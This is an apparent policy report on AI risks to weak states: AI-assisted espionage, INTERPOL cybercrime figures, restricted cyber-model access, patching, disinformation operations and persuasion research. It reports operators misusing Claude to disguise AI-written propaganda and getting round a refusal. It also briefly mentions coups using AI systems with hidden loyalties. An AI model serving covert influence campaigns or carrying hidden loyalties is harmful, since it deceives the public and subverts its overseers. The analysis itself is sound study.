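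One of the exceptions was the government technology authority of a North African country that Anthropic doesn't name. The group used stolen credentials to enter the authority's network and then took over the server that managed its accounts. The group obtained more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

The stolen credentials got the group in. AI helped at every stage of the wider campaign, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material, but Anthropic doesn't report separately what AI did in this break-in. A Russian intelligence service could have stolen from a poorly defended agency without AI, but AI may have influenced its decision to do so. An espionage team with enough work in Ukraine might once have left North Africa alone, and automation gives it time for more targets. This is a guess about motive, and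 the authority may have been on Moscow's target list for years.

AI also let the group rebuild its tools whenever security products began detecting them. Anthropic argues that this reverses an old advantage of defenders, who could make a hacker's expensive software useless by publishing a way to detect it. A ministry that relies only on commercial antivirus software would lose more from this change than a rich government that can pay people to watch for suspicious behaviour.

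The number of possible targets is growing. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) cites an African Union estimate that about 45 African governments now deliver services through digital systems. Even South Africa, which leads the continent in developing AI, hasn't set up the cybersecurity coordination centre its government promised a decade ago.

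### What INTERPOL's 55% measures

INTERPOL (2026), the international police organization, said in an August 2026 press release that AI "is enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa", a figure that the Institute for Security Studies and others have repeated. The figure means something different in the report it comes from, INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026).

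INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries, and 36 replied. One question asked how often the cybercrime cases they saw in 2025 had used AI, with answers ranging from "never" to "frequently" and a "not sure" option. Of the countries that replied, 55% appear to have seen AI used in some cases, 47% occasionally and 8% frequently. The report describes these figures as shares of cases, but a single case can't involve AI occasionally, and 17 and 3 of the 36 replies come to 47% and 8%.

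If so, 20 countries said that they had seen AI in cybercrime at least occasionally, which reveals very little about the share of crimes. Suppose that every country had the same number of cases, and that AI played a part in 30% of them where the answer was "frequently", 5% where it was "occasionally" and 1% everywhere else. The overall share would be

$$\frac{3 \times 30\% + 17 \times 5\% + 16 \times 1\%}{36} \approx 5\%$$

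These percentages are invented, but they are as consistent with the survey as 55% is.

"Involved" also covers very different uses of AI. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in an email counts the same as one whose software breaks into a bank by itself. Police also have to recognise that AI was used, and only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, according to the survey. Officers could miss well-written fakes, or blame AI for any scam that looks unusually professional. The report is also inconsistent about one of its main examples, PromptLock, a program that uses AI to write its own malicious code. It appears in one chapter as an emerging strain of ransomware and in another as an academic concept.

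The figures for losses have a different problem. The report says that reported losses from cybercrime rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, and the number of victims from 35,000 to 87,000. Those numbers match the results of two police operations almost exactly:

| | Operation Serengeti, 2024 | Operation Serengeti 2.0, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | About three months |
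| African countries taking part | 19 | 18 |
| Victims | More than 35,000 | 87,858 |
| Losses | Nearly $193 million | About $485 million |

The 2024 column comes from INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024), and the 2025 totals come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol-Led African Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 1209 Arrests*. Each year's figures cover a separate investigation, so the apparent growth in crime seems to be growth in what investigators uncovered. One investment fraud in Zambia, with 65,000 victims, accounted for $300 million of the 2025 total. Without it, losses would have been about $185 million, slightly less than the year before.

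INTERPOL says AI-facilitated scams were among the main causes of the increase. In its account of the Zambian fraud, Infosecurity Magazine mentions fake cryptocurrency advertisements and fraudulent apps, but not AI. Actual losses across Africa are surely much larger than either total, and INTERPOL separately cites estimates of at least $5 billion for 2025. Losses may well be rising too, but the comparison between 2024 and 2025 can't establish that, or how much AI contributed.

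The report is more useful on where attacks happen and why they work. South Africa accounted for 92% of the ransomware that the security company TrendAI detected in Africa in 2025. That share may be inflated because TrendAI probably has more customers there than elsewhere on the continent, but South Africa also has more targets. Another INTERPOL partner, the Shadowserver Foundation, found more than 6,000 weaknesses across Africa that the report describes as publicly known and easy to exploit, so attackers hardly needed AI to find them.

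### Who has had access to Mythos

The same abilities can help defenders, if they can get them. Access to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders, and to the later Mythos models has widened in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 organizations, mainly American technology companies and banks |
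| 2 June | About 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water, health and telecoms companies |
| 12 June | Nobody could use the new Mythos 5 after the US order against foreign access |
| 26 June | "Certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again |
| 9 November | Approved organizations could use Mythos 5.2 after applying |

Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) describes the first two steps, and Fortune (2026) quotes the US Commerce Department's letter about trusted partners.

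None of the countries named so far as having access to Claude Mythos is a low-capacity state. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of eight European countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) and six others (Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand). All but India are rich, and all are friendly to the United States. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that only a small number of undisclosed organizations in India got access.

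The list may be incomplete. It has 14 countries, but the expansion covered more than 15 and Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). An African telecoms company could be among them. But if a poor country's government had been using Mythos to check its own tax system, someone would probably have publicized it.

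The formal rules on access have been more open since November. According to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026), Anthropic now sells Fable 5.2 to anyone on a paid plan and keeps Mythos 5.2 for vetted groups. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards on cyber and biology. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in the software directory TrustList, security organizations can apply for access through a verification programme, and Mythos costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes.

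That is cheap. If a ministry had Mythos read 100 million tokens of its software and write 10 million tokens of findings, it would pay

$$100 \times \$8 + 10 \times \$40 = \$1{,}200$$

which is less than a month's pay for a security analyst in many countries. Approval is likely to be harder. Glasswing required its members to meet security standards first, which makes sense for a tool that can also attack, but a ministry that runs pirated software would probably fail. If the current programme sets similar conditions, the governments with the worst defences are the least likely to qualify for help with them.

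Other developers also limit access. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Choosing a patron or joining with others

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an analysis from the British think tank Chatham House, discusses what "middle powers" outside this circle can do. These are countries with some international influence but no leading AI companies. When the analysis appeared on 3 June, the British AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, the EU had an offer of access after talks, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its own restricted cyber model. Most other governments and central banks had no such access, and the analysis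 warns that they could come to depend on American firms for their security.

Chatham House sees two options. A country can align itself with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or it can coordinate with other countries in the same position. Chatham House prefers coordination, mainly because alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The US order against foreign access showed this nine days later, when close American allies lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else.

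Chatham House proposes that coordination start from an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. The network would share warnings and support cross-border rapid response teams. Chatham House also recommends groups in which companies and governments exchange information, as the cybersecurity industry already has, and emergency channels to the big powers through countries such as Switzerland or Singapore. The network's members could negotiate as a bloc, appealing to AI companies' need for customers' trust and their interest in avoiding widespread disruption.

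The argument is weaker for low-capacity states, because their business matters much less to an AI company than Japan's or the EU's. A weak state also has fewer people to send to meetings, and it has little information to share if its staff don't notice attacks. It could still gain a lot as a junior member, because other members can pass on warnings with almost no effort.

For Africa, joint exercises may be more useful than further agreements. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) argues that the continent has enough legal frameworks and that its institutions need to work together better under pressure. It proposes a regular exercise modelled on NATO's Locked Shields, which had about 4,000 participants from 41 countries in 2026. Police, banks, telecoms companies and response teams would practise responding to incidents such as an attack on a government identity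 system.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

Which governments learn of a danger first can matter as much as which have access to a model. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

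The first public warning came from Washington on 2 December, and it was confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices from that day. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. A foreign official reading both would have known that something was wrong but not how urgently to act.

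The companies have not named any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. There is a good case for this secrecy, because publishing the weakness before anyone had replaced the affected systems would let every capable attacker exploit it, and the slowest governments would suffer most. But the US government has had the information for longer than others, and outsiders don't know how much longer. The NSA spies on foreign governments as well as protecting American ones. No one has reported that it has used these findings, but a country that Washington regards as unfriendly has no way to check whether it has.

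Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards. These encryption methods rest on different mathematics and should resist quantum computers. The advice to everyone is therefore to switch to them. The two companies had planned to take several years to switch and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

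Few low-capacity states could match that. Some of the work will happen without them, because the makers of phones, browsers and cloud services can switch their customers through ordinary updates. Equipment that the government has to replace itself is harder. Suppose a country has issued 10 million identity cards whose chips use an older method, and its offices can replace 5,000 a day. The job would take 2,000 working days, or about eight years. Nobody outside the companies and the governments they have told can say whether such cards are affected. New encryption also can't protect ministry messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded. The service could read them later if the old method fails.

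A government that buys replacements should also make sure it can change them again. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No working system was affected, but a country that had built a method like HAWK permanently into its identity cards would have had to replace the cards.

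### Cheap AI defence and the problem of installing patches

There is a serious case that AI will help weak states more than strong ones. Once a software company repairs a flaw, every customer can have the repair, including those who couldn't have found the flaw themselves. Niger's ministries can benefit when Microsoft uses Mythos on Windows, even if Niger has no access to Mythos. By June 2026, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Capacity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use, and estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Of the 1,752 that reviewers had checked, more than 90% were real.

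AI could also stand in for the specialists that poor governments can't hire or keep. A ministry with one overworked administrator could use AI to monitor its systems overnight for the first time, while a strong state with 500 analysts gains only a little from adding it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies signed a letter in August 2026 arguing that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up for years. The companies called this the defenders' window and expected attacks to become more numerous and more complicated in the months ahead.

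The argument fails if nobody installs the patches. Anthropic itself says that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck. People now have to confirm and report the flaws, then write and deploy the patches, and customers have to do the last step themselves. The hackers who attacked Albania used a flaw whose patch had been available for two years. A ministry that uses pirated software may not receive patches at all.

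Finding more flaws can even make things worse for a government that installs repairs slowly, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one government takes 5 days to install a patch and another takes 60. A flaw is dangerous from the day attackers have a working attack until the day the patch is in. Adding up those days for every flaw gives:

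| | Installs in 5 days | Installs in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 patches a year, attackers need 30 days | 0 | 300 |
| 10 patches a year, attackers need 2 days | 30 | 580 |
| 100 patches a year, attackers need 2 days | 300 | 5,800 |

In the second row, AI helps attackers work faster, and in the third it helps defenders find ten times as many flaws. Both governments then have more dangerous days, but the slow one has far more. If patches installed themselves within a day, neither government would have any dangerous days.

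Software companies still have reason to look for flaws. The flaws exist whether or not companies look for them, and an attacker who finds one first can use it against everybody, with no patch to install. The table leaves out the benefit of companies finding flaws before attackers do, which could be large.

Automatic updates already keep most phones and cloud services patched, but old servers are harder to update. Administrators put off patching them because an update might break the only program that prints pension cheques, and nobody has a spare machine to test it on. AI could probably help by testing the update and rewriting the parts that break, but someone would still have to give it access and catch its mistakes. In INTERPOL's survey, 33% of agencies used AI to detect threats, and 92% named a lack of technical expertise as the main barrier to adopting it.

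Letting the supplier handle updates also makes a government more dependent on it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world in a morning. The risk is probably worth taking for a ministry that would otherwise go two years without a patch.

Patches wouldn't have stopped the Russian group from using stolen credentials in North Africa, but requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, makes a stolen password much less useful. INTERPOL attributes the theft of 500,000 records from Namibia's national telecoms company in December 2024 to a simpler failure, in which staff left an administrators' page open to the internet. Someone with the job of looking for such pages and the authority to close them can find one without Mythos.

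## AI-made disinformation where institutions are weak

Disinformation, meaning false material that people spread on purpose, harms a government only if others believe it and act on it, whereas a hacker can shut down a ministry without persuading anyone. Some influence operations already use AI for much of their work, so there is direct evidence from real campaigns, as well as from experiments on how well AI persuades. Most of the experiments took place in rich countries.

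### How a false message harms a government

For disinformation to destabilize a country, someone has to produce it and get it to an audience. Part of that audience has to believe it, and some of the believers have to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done.

| Stage | What AI changes | Where weak institutions matter |
|---|---|---|
| Production | One person can write, translate and illustrate what used to take an office | The authorities rarely trace the producers, or are the producers |
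| Distribution | Software can run many accounts at once | Platforms moderate local languages poorly |
| Belief | Forged voices and faces look real, and chatbots argue well | There are few fact-checkers, and people distrust official denials |
| Action | Chatbots can also urge people to act | Police may not stop a mob, and officers may already be considering a coup |

So far AI has mainly made disinformation cheaper to produce. As an invented example, suppose a campaign publishes 1,000 posts, 1% of them spread beyond its own accounts, and each of those reaches 5,000 different people. If 10% of these 50,000 people believe the message and one believer in 1,000 acts on it, five people act. With ten times as many posts, fifty people would act if nothing else changed. But the audience has no more time to read, so a smaller share of the posts would probably spread.

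Disinformation can lead to a lynching by persuading a few dozen people, far fewer than the thousands of voters it takes to swing a national election. By 2019, false messages had already led to killings in Sri Lanka and Myanmar, where they spread on Facebook, and in India, where they spread on WhatsApp, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019).

Weak institutions matter most in how disinformation spreads and whether people believe it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites research from Ethiopia and Mali in which fact-checkers avoided sensitive political claims because they were under pressure and had difficulty finding reliable sources. In a survey of Malian journalists and media workers, about 68% worried about censorship or censored themselves, particularly on security and justice.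 The rumours that could most damage a government may therefore not be fact-checked.

Platforms don't make up for weak institutions. Meta, YouTube and X have all cut back their moderation teams, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*. Much of the disinformation also spreads through private chats. Gondwe (2025), in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, found AI-made fakes circulating in a set of 47 political WhatsApp groups, where encryption prevents WhatsApp from reading messages. But the number of accredited fact-checking organizations in Africa has grown, according to the German broadcaster DW.

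Language models write many African languages badly. Schroeder and colleagues describe a "double asymmetry" in which this makes disinformation campaigns harder to automate, but moderation and fact-checking software also works badly in those languages. Attackers can get around the problem by writing in French or hiring local speakers, while moderators have to understand whatever people post.

### AI swarms in Mali and Ethiopia

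The most ambitious form of AI disinformation would be a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a coordinated system of AI agents that keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common influence goal with some independence from their operators. A thousand accounts that repost the same text on a schedule are not a swarm, because they neither adapt nor divide up the work.

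Schroeder and colleagues place swarms at the top of a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct a set of invented personas, each with its own identity.
3. Agents adjust their messages and targets to the response they get, with less supervision.
4. Agents also change their own intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves.

Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Small open-weight models on ordinary computers can already write short political messages in the voice of a given persona, but nobody has tested them in a coordinated real-world campaign. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations first, in which AI produces and translates large volumes of text and local people provide credibility, knowledge of the dialect and political judgement.

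Mali is an example of a fragmented information environment. The army, Tuareg-led movements, jihadists, foreign governments and contractors push competing accounts of the war, and bloggers and citizen reporters often pass on claims before anyone can verify them. An AI campaign could go unnoticed among so many sources, but its direct audience might be small. In one snapshot of Twitter, researchers identified 56,505 accounts as Malian, in a country of more than 20 million people.

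In Ethiopia the state is much better organized. During the civil war of 2020 to 2022, the government and its supporters used Twitter to present the Tigray People's Liberation Front as a threat to the country's existence and Western criticism as neo-colonial. The government has since built a "media army" of officials, paid activists and influencers, and it uses the language of fact-checking in its own messages. On X and TikTok, pro-government accounts have helped spread AI-made images, video and music promoting Ethiopia's claim to a Red Sea port.

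In Mali, AI might help several armed groups undermine whoever governs, whereas in Ethiopia it would strengthen a government that already directs a large propaganda network. This is a forecast by Schroeder and colleagues, who chose Mali because they expected the danger to be especially serious there. The case can therefore illustrate how a swarm might do harm, but not how likely that harm is.

### What AI-assisted campaigns have achieved

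Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes several influence operations that used its Claude models in poor or middle-income countries. The company rated each on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within a single community on one platform) to Category Six (an operation that provokes a policy response or a call to violence).

| | Central African Republic | Congo (DRC) | Kenya | Bangladesh |
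|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A Russian speaker in the capital | A French advertising agency | One unidentified person, probably local | One person in a rural district |
| Output | Daily radio and social media content | 318 articles, out of at least 8,913 worldwide | Batches of 50 tweets | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories |
| Side it mainly supported | The government and Russia | The government | The government | A party that had lost power in 2024 |
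| Breakout Scale | Four | Two | One | Three |

The operation in the Central African Republic spread furthest because it had a radio station. Russia's Wagner Group, a mercenary company, had created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017, according to an investigation that Anthropic cites. The operator used Claude to write material in favour of Russia and against France, and told it to remove the signs of AI-written text. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the content. (The Institute for Security Studies describes "a web of fake radio stations", but Anthropic's account concerns one real station.)

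The operator also used Claude to manage staff. Claude drafted contracts that required employees to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, scored their articles and recommended whom to dismiss. The operator tracked opposition politicians and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the accusations to anonymous sources.

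The Congolese articles came from a network of about 70 invented news sites, each paired with an account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. Anthropic traced the network to LKM, a French company that apparently did political work for any paying client. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the network's content attracted little visible interest from real readers. In Kenya, the operator used one template to request both advertisements for shops and tweets that looked like spontaneous public opinion. The tweets were to praise a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claim that the opposition was falling apart.

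None of these four campaigns was a swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define it. The Kenyan tweets fit the first level of their scale and the invented newsrooms the second. The Bangladeshi operator automated almost everything, from fake headlines to videos queued a month ahead, but nothing in the described process adapted to the audience.

Anthropic found that most content from the influence operations it investigated drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state broadcasters. Audiences were small partly because the company can see an operation while people are still preparing it, and it closed several accounts before they had built a following. The ratings also measure how far content spread, so they don't measure how many listeners in Bangui believed what they heard.

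Other campaigns have reached far more people. After an American general criticized Burkina Faso's junta, 165 Facebook accounts spread a false claim that Vladimir Putin had sent special forces to protect its leader, Ibrahim Traoré. The claim got more than 10.9 million views in ten days, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. That count may include repeat views, and many viewers may have lived outside Burkina Faso, but a network of that size can find an audience if its message is popular.

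The three African operations in the table mostly supported sitting governments, as did the Facebook campaign. Fans or agents of Traoré have also circulated AI-made videos in which Beyoncé and the Pope appear to endorse him. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Propaganda for Burkina Faso Junta Leader* (2025) describes the videos as a way to glorify him and suppress dissent. If such propaganda works, it probably makes a coup or an uprising against these governments less likely. It could still destabilize a neighbour, since the Congolese articles supported one side in an ongoing conflict.

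### Radio and people who are offline

Schroeder and colleagues cite an International Telecommunication Union estimate that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. They also cite a survey of 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025 in which radio was the most widely used source of news. A mobile phone doesn't necessarily provide internet access. Benin has more mobile connections than people, but an internet access rate of only 32%.

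Low internet access limits what fake accounts can do directly, but the people who are online include the journalists, politicians, teachers, religious leaders and civil servants whom others listen to. Suppose 36% of a country's people are online and a false story reaches 5% of them, or 1.8% of the population. If a radio host with an audience of 20% of the population then repeats the story, about eleven times as many people hear it.

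When a radio station repeats a story from social media, listeners can't see warning signs such as a two-week-old account or forty others posting the same sentence. They also don't see any fact-checker's label on the original post. Journalists and diplomats who treat social media as a measure of public opinion may also mistake the posts of a few hundred fake accounts for the views of the country.

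Schroeder and colleagues base this argument on a 1950s theory of mass communication, in which influential people pass on and interpret what the media report. They have not measured how often African radio hosts repeat AI-made claims. A host can also stop a rumour by phoning someone who knows the facts, and a weak state with many independent stations may be safer in this respect than one where everybody listens to the same broadcaster. The Russian operation in Bangui ran the station itself, so it did not need to deceive a host.

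### How well AI persuades

Chatbots are very persuasive when people argue with them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 study, researchers had chatbots argue with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. The main American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around ten percentage points. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

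A British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found similar effects with about 77,000 people, 19 models and some 700 political topics. Particle News' *Peer-reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports that neither study found much benefit from tailoring arguments to the individual, and that messages packed with factual claims worked best, although many of the claims were wrong. The finding on tailoring is some evidence against the fear that AI will succeed by matching messages to each ethnic or religious group. But adjusting an argument to someone's age or party is different from imitating a neighbour's dialect and grievances, which neither study tested in a divided society.

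Later work extended these results. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with competitive debaters, including four world champions.

All of these experiments gave people a persuasive conversation that they might never have had otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.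 Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The estimate of one percentage point is too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people in the hidden group never encountered the subject at all, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. That explains only part of the weak result. Being in the hidden group raised a person's chance of receiving the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who received it was about

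$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The participants also noticed something. They rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that suspicion of bias can also reduce persuasion. American or Chinese chatbots might therefore be less persuasive to a population that regards them as foreign propaganda. But the surveys that Abungu and colleagues cite suggest that people in several developing countries trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and nobody knows whether that trust or the suspicion of foreign chatbots would matter more.

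None of the experiments that have reported results took place in a clearly low-capacity state. The closest was in Kenya, whose government is considerably more capable than Mali's or South Sudan's. Wack and Prochaska (2026), in *Making Sense of AI-Generated Disinformation*, showed 7,000 people a fake video of presidential candidates discussing a corrupt scheme, along with comments from supposed viewers. When the comments didn't mention that the video was fake, support for the targeted politician fell. Sceptical comments restored some of it. People were also quicker to dismiss a fake that attacked their own candidate. Ordinary commenters can therefore do some of fact-checkers' work in a country with few professionals, though a network of false accounts could fill the comments with posts that treat the video as real.

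A trial in Benin, which runs until June 2027, may soon provide better evidence. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke et al., 2026) describes a plan to recruit about 3,000 university students around the presidential election of April 2026. The researchers planned to encourage two-thirds of the students to use a chatbot through WhatsApp, half of them with a fact-checking tool as well. When they registered the trial, they knew of no causal evidence on the political effects of chatbots from a comparable low-income setting. The trial uses an ordinary chatbot, so it will not measure the effect of one instructed to persuade.

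Experiments like these measure average changes in opinion, which is the right measure for an election. But a coup or a massacre depends on far fewer people, who may already be angry, armed or frightened. A message could push fifty of these people to act even if it had no detectable effect on the average citizen.

### Gabon's New Year video

The best-known case linking a suspected deepfake (a realistic AI forgery of a real person) to a coup comes from Gabon. President Ali Bongo fell ill in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. The government gave vague and sometimes conflicting accounts until December, when the vice president said that Bongo had suffered a stroke. On 31 December the government released a video of Bongo's New Year address. His face looked stiff, and he blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. An opposition politician, Bruno Ben Moubamba,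 called the video a deepfake.

A week later, on 7 January 2019, a small group of soldiers seized the state radio station and announced that they were taking over. They cited the address as a reason to doubt that Bongo could still govern. Security forces retook the station within hours. A lieutenant led the plot, and coups by junior officers usually fail. Enough officers apparently still expected this one to fail, which means, in the earlier numerical example, that they put its chance of success below 60%.

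Experts couldn't tell at first whether the video of Bongo was a deepfake. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told Mother Jones that something looked wrong but that he couldn't be sure. Deeptrace Labs, a company that detected fake videos, didn't think it was a deepfake but wasn't certain. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves*. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* gives illness, make-up and cosmetic surgery as the most plausible explanation for Bongo's appearance.

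So AI probably wasn't used to make the video, and it may have contributed little to the coup. The president could barely move his face in the recording, which was a reason to doubt his fitness for office even if the recording was genuine. The soldiers could cite it without believing it was forged. They may also have planned the coup before they saw the video and used it as a pretext.

Doubt about whether a video is real can still weaken a government, because it removes a cheap way to end a rumour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think there is a 50% chance that their president is incapacitated. A healthy president would appear in a convincing video 90% of the time. If the government had only a 5% chance of producing one for an incapacitated president, then after seeing the video people should put the chance that he is incapacitated at

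$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 5\%$$

Now suppose software makes forgery easy, and people think the government would forge the video 60% of the time if it had to. The same calculation gives 40%, so a genuine video hardly reassures anyone. A government that people trust not to lie keeps most of the benefit of a genuine video, even if it has the same software.

Gabon's government had given people little reason to trust it. The Bongo family had held the presidency since 1967, and admitting that President Ali Bongo was unfit would have triggered an election within 60 days. The authorities also censored news sites that questioned his health, according to Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*. That silenced some of the few people who might have confirmed that the video of him was genuine.

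### A false coup in France

In December 2025 an invented coup reached a much larger audience and did far less damage. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used AI to make a video in which journalists reported that a colonel had seized power in France. He posted it on TikTok on 9 December and then on Facebook, where it spread quickly, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). Most reports cite more than 12 million views, though one cites more than 16 million. He told reporters that he had earned seven euros and had also wanted to answer "lies" about countries in the Sahel.

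A worried African head of state messaged President Emmanuel Macron to ask what was happening. Macron said he laughed at first. heise online's *Fake news about coup* reports that Facebook then refused a French request to remove the video because it didn't break the company's rules. The teenager eventually deleted it himself.

There is no sign that any French officer took the video for a real coup. People in Paris could see for themselves that nothing was happening, and dozens of independent news organizations would have reported tanks in the streets. The army also had no recent history of overthrowing presidents. A similar video about a country with two coups in the past five years would be easier to believe, particularly at night with the mobile network down. Comparing France with Gabon can't show which of these factors mattered, because the countries differ in too many ways, and the French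 case involved a fake coup while Gabon's involved a sick president.

The most dangerous forgery would probably be a fake order in the chief of staff's voice, sent during a real coup. If the order were broadcast, each officer would know that the others had heard it too, which a private WhatsApp message wouldn't achieve. But plotters who could broadcast it would already hold a station, and a real general's voice would serve them just as well. AI would therefore help them most if they couldn't recruit a general.

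### Making denials believable

Bongo's government could have done more to end the rumours by letting independent doctors or journalists meet him. An unscripted live appearance recorded by several stations is much harder to dismiss than a short edited video. Armies can agree in advance on a second channel through which commanders can confirm orders. This costs almost nothing, but a president who is afraid of his commanders may not want them to talk to each other so easily.

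In *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2024) tested ways to discourage Facebook users from sharing false claims about Covid-19, with more than 7,000 participants in each country. A simple prompt to think about accuracy made people less willing to share such claims. It is unclear whether this would work on a rumour of a coup, which people have an urgent reason to pass on.

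Removing the accounts behind a disinformation campaign is harder when the government runs them. Before Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated deception, and the government responded by blocking Facebook. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want outside researchers to have access to platform data and regional bodies such as the African Union to share warnings. They also want protection for anonymous critics.

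Corrections also have to reach people who don't use the internet. A planned experiment, *Russian Disinformation in Kenya*, will compare warnings on radio with warnings on social media, and warnings from a local fact-checking group with those from the European Union. The experiment will measure whether people intend to share a message online, so it won't show whether a radio warning stops people from repeating it in person.

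## Are low-capacity states more exposed than strong or less digital ones?

Low-capacity states are not necessarily the most exposed to advanced AI, though they tend to have weak cyber defences and many have restless armies. The frontier developers and the most automated armed forces are in strong states. Some weak states have so few computers that a hacker could do them little harm. AI might also help a weak government collect taxes and run its services, which would make that government harder to bring down.

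### Strong states as the bigger prize

The coups Forethought describes, which use obedient robot soldiers or AI systems with hidden loyalties, need a government that already runs on AI. The United States and China are closest to that, and they have the companies where someone could plant a hidden loyalty. Taking over either government would also gain someone far more than taking over Chad's, so more people have a reason to try. Ordinary hackers already favour rich targets. About 70% of the cyber incidents the World Bank counted from news reports were in high-income countries.

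This argument mostly concerns two countries. Norway and Australia are also strong states but have no leading AI developer. Like poor countries, they buy advanced AI from abroad, though their ministries are better staffed to manage it.

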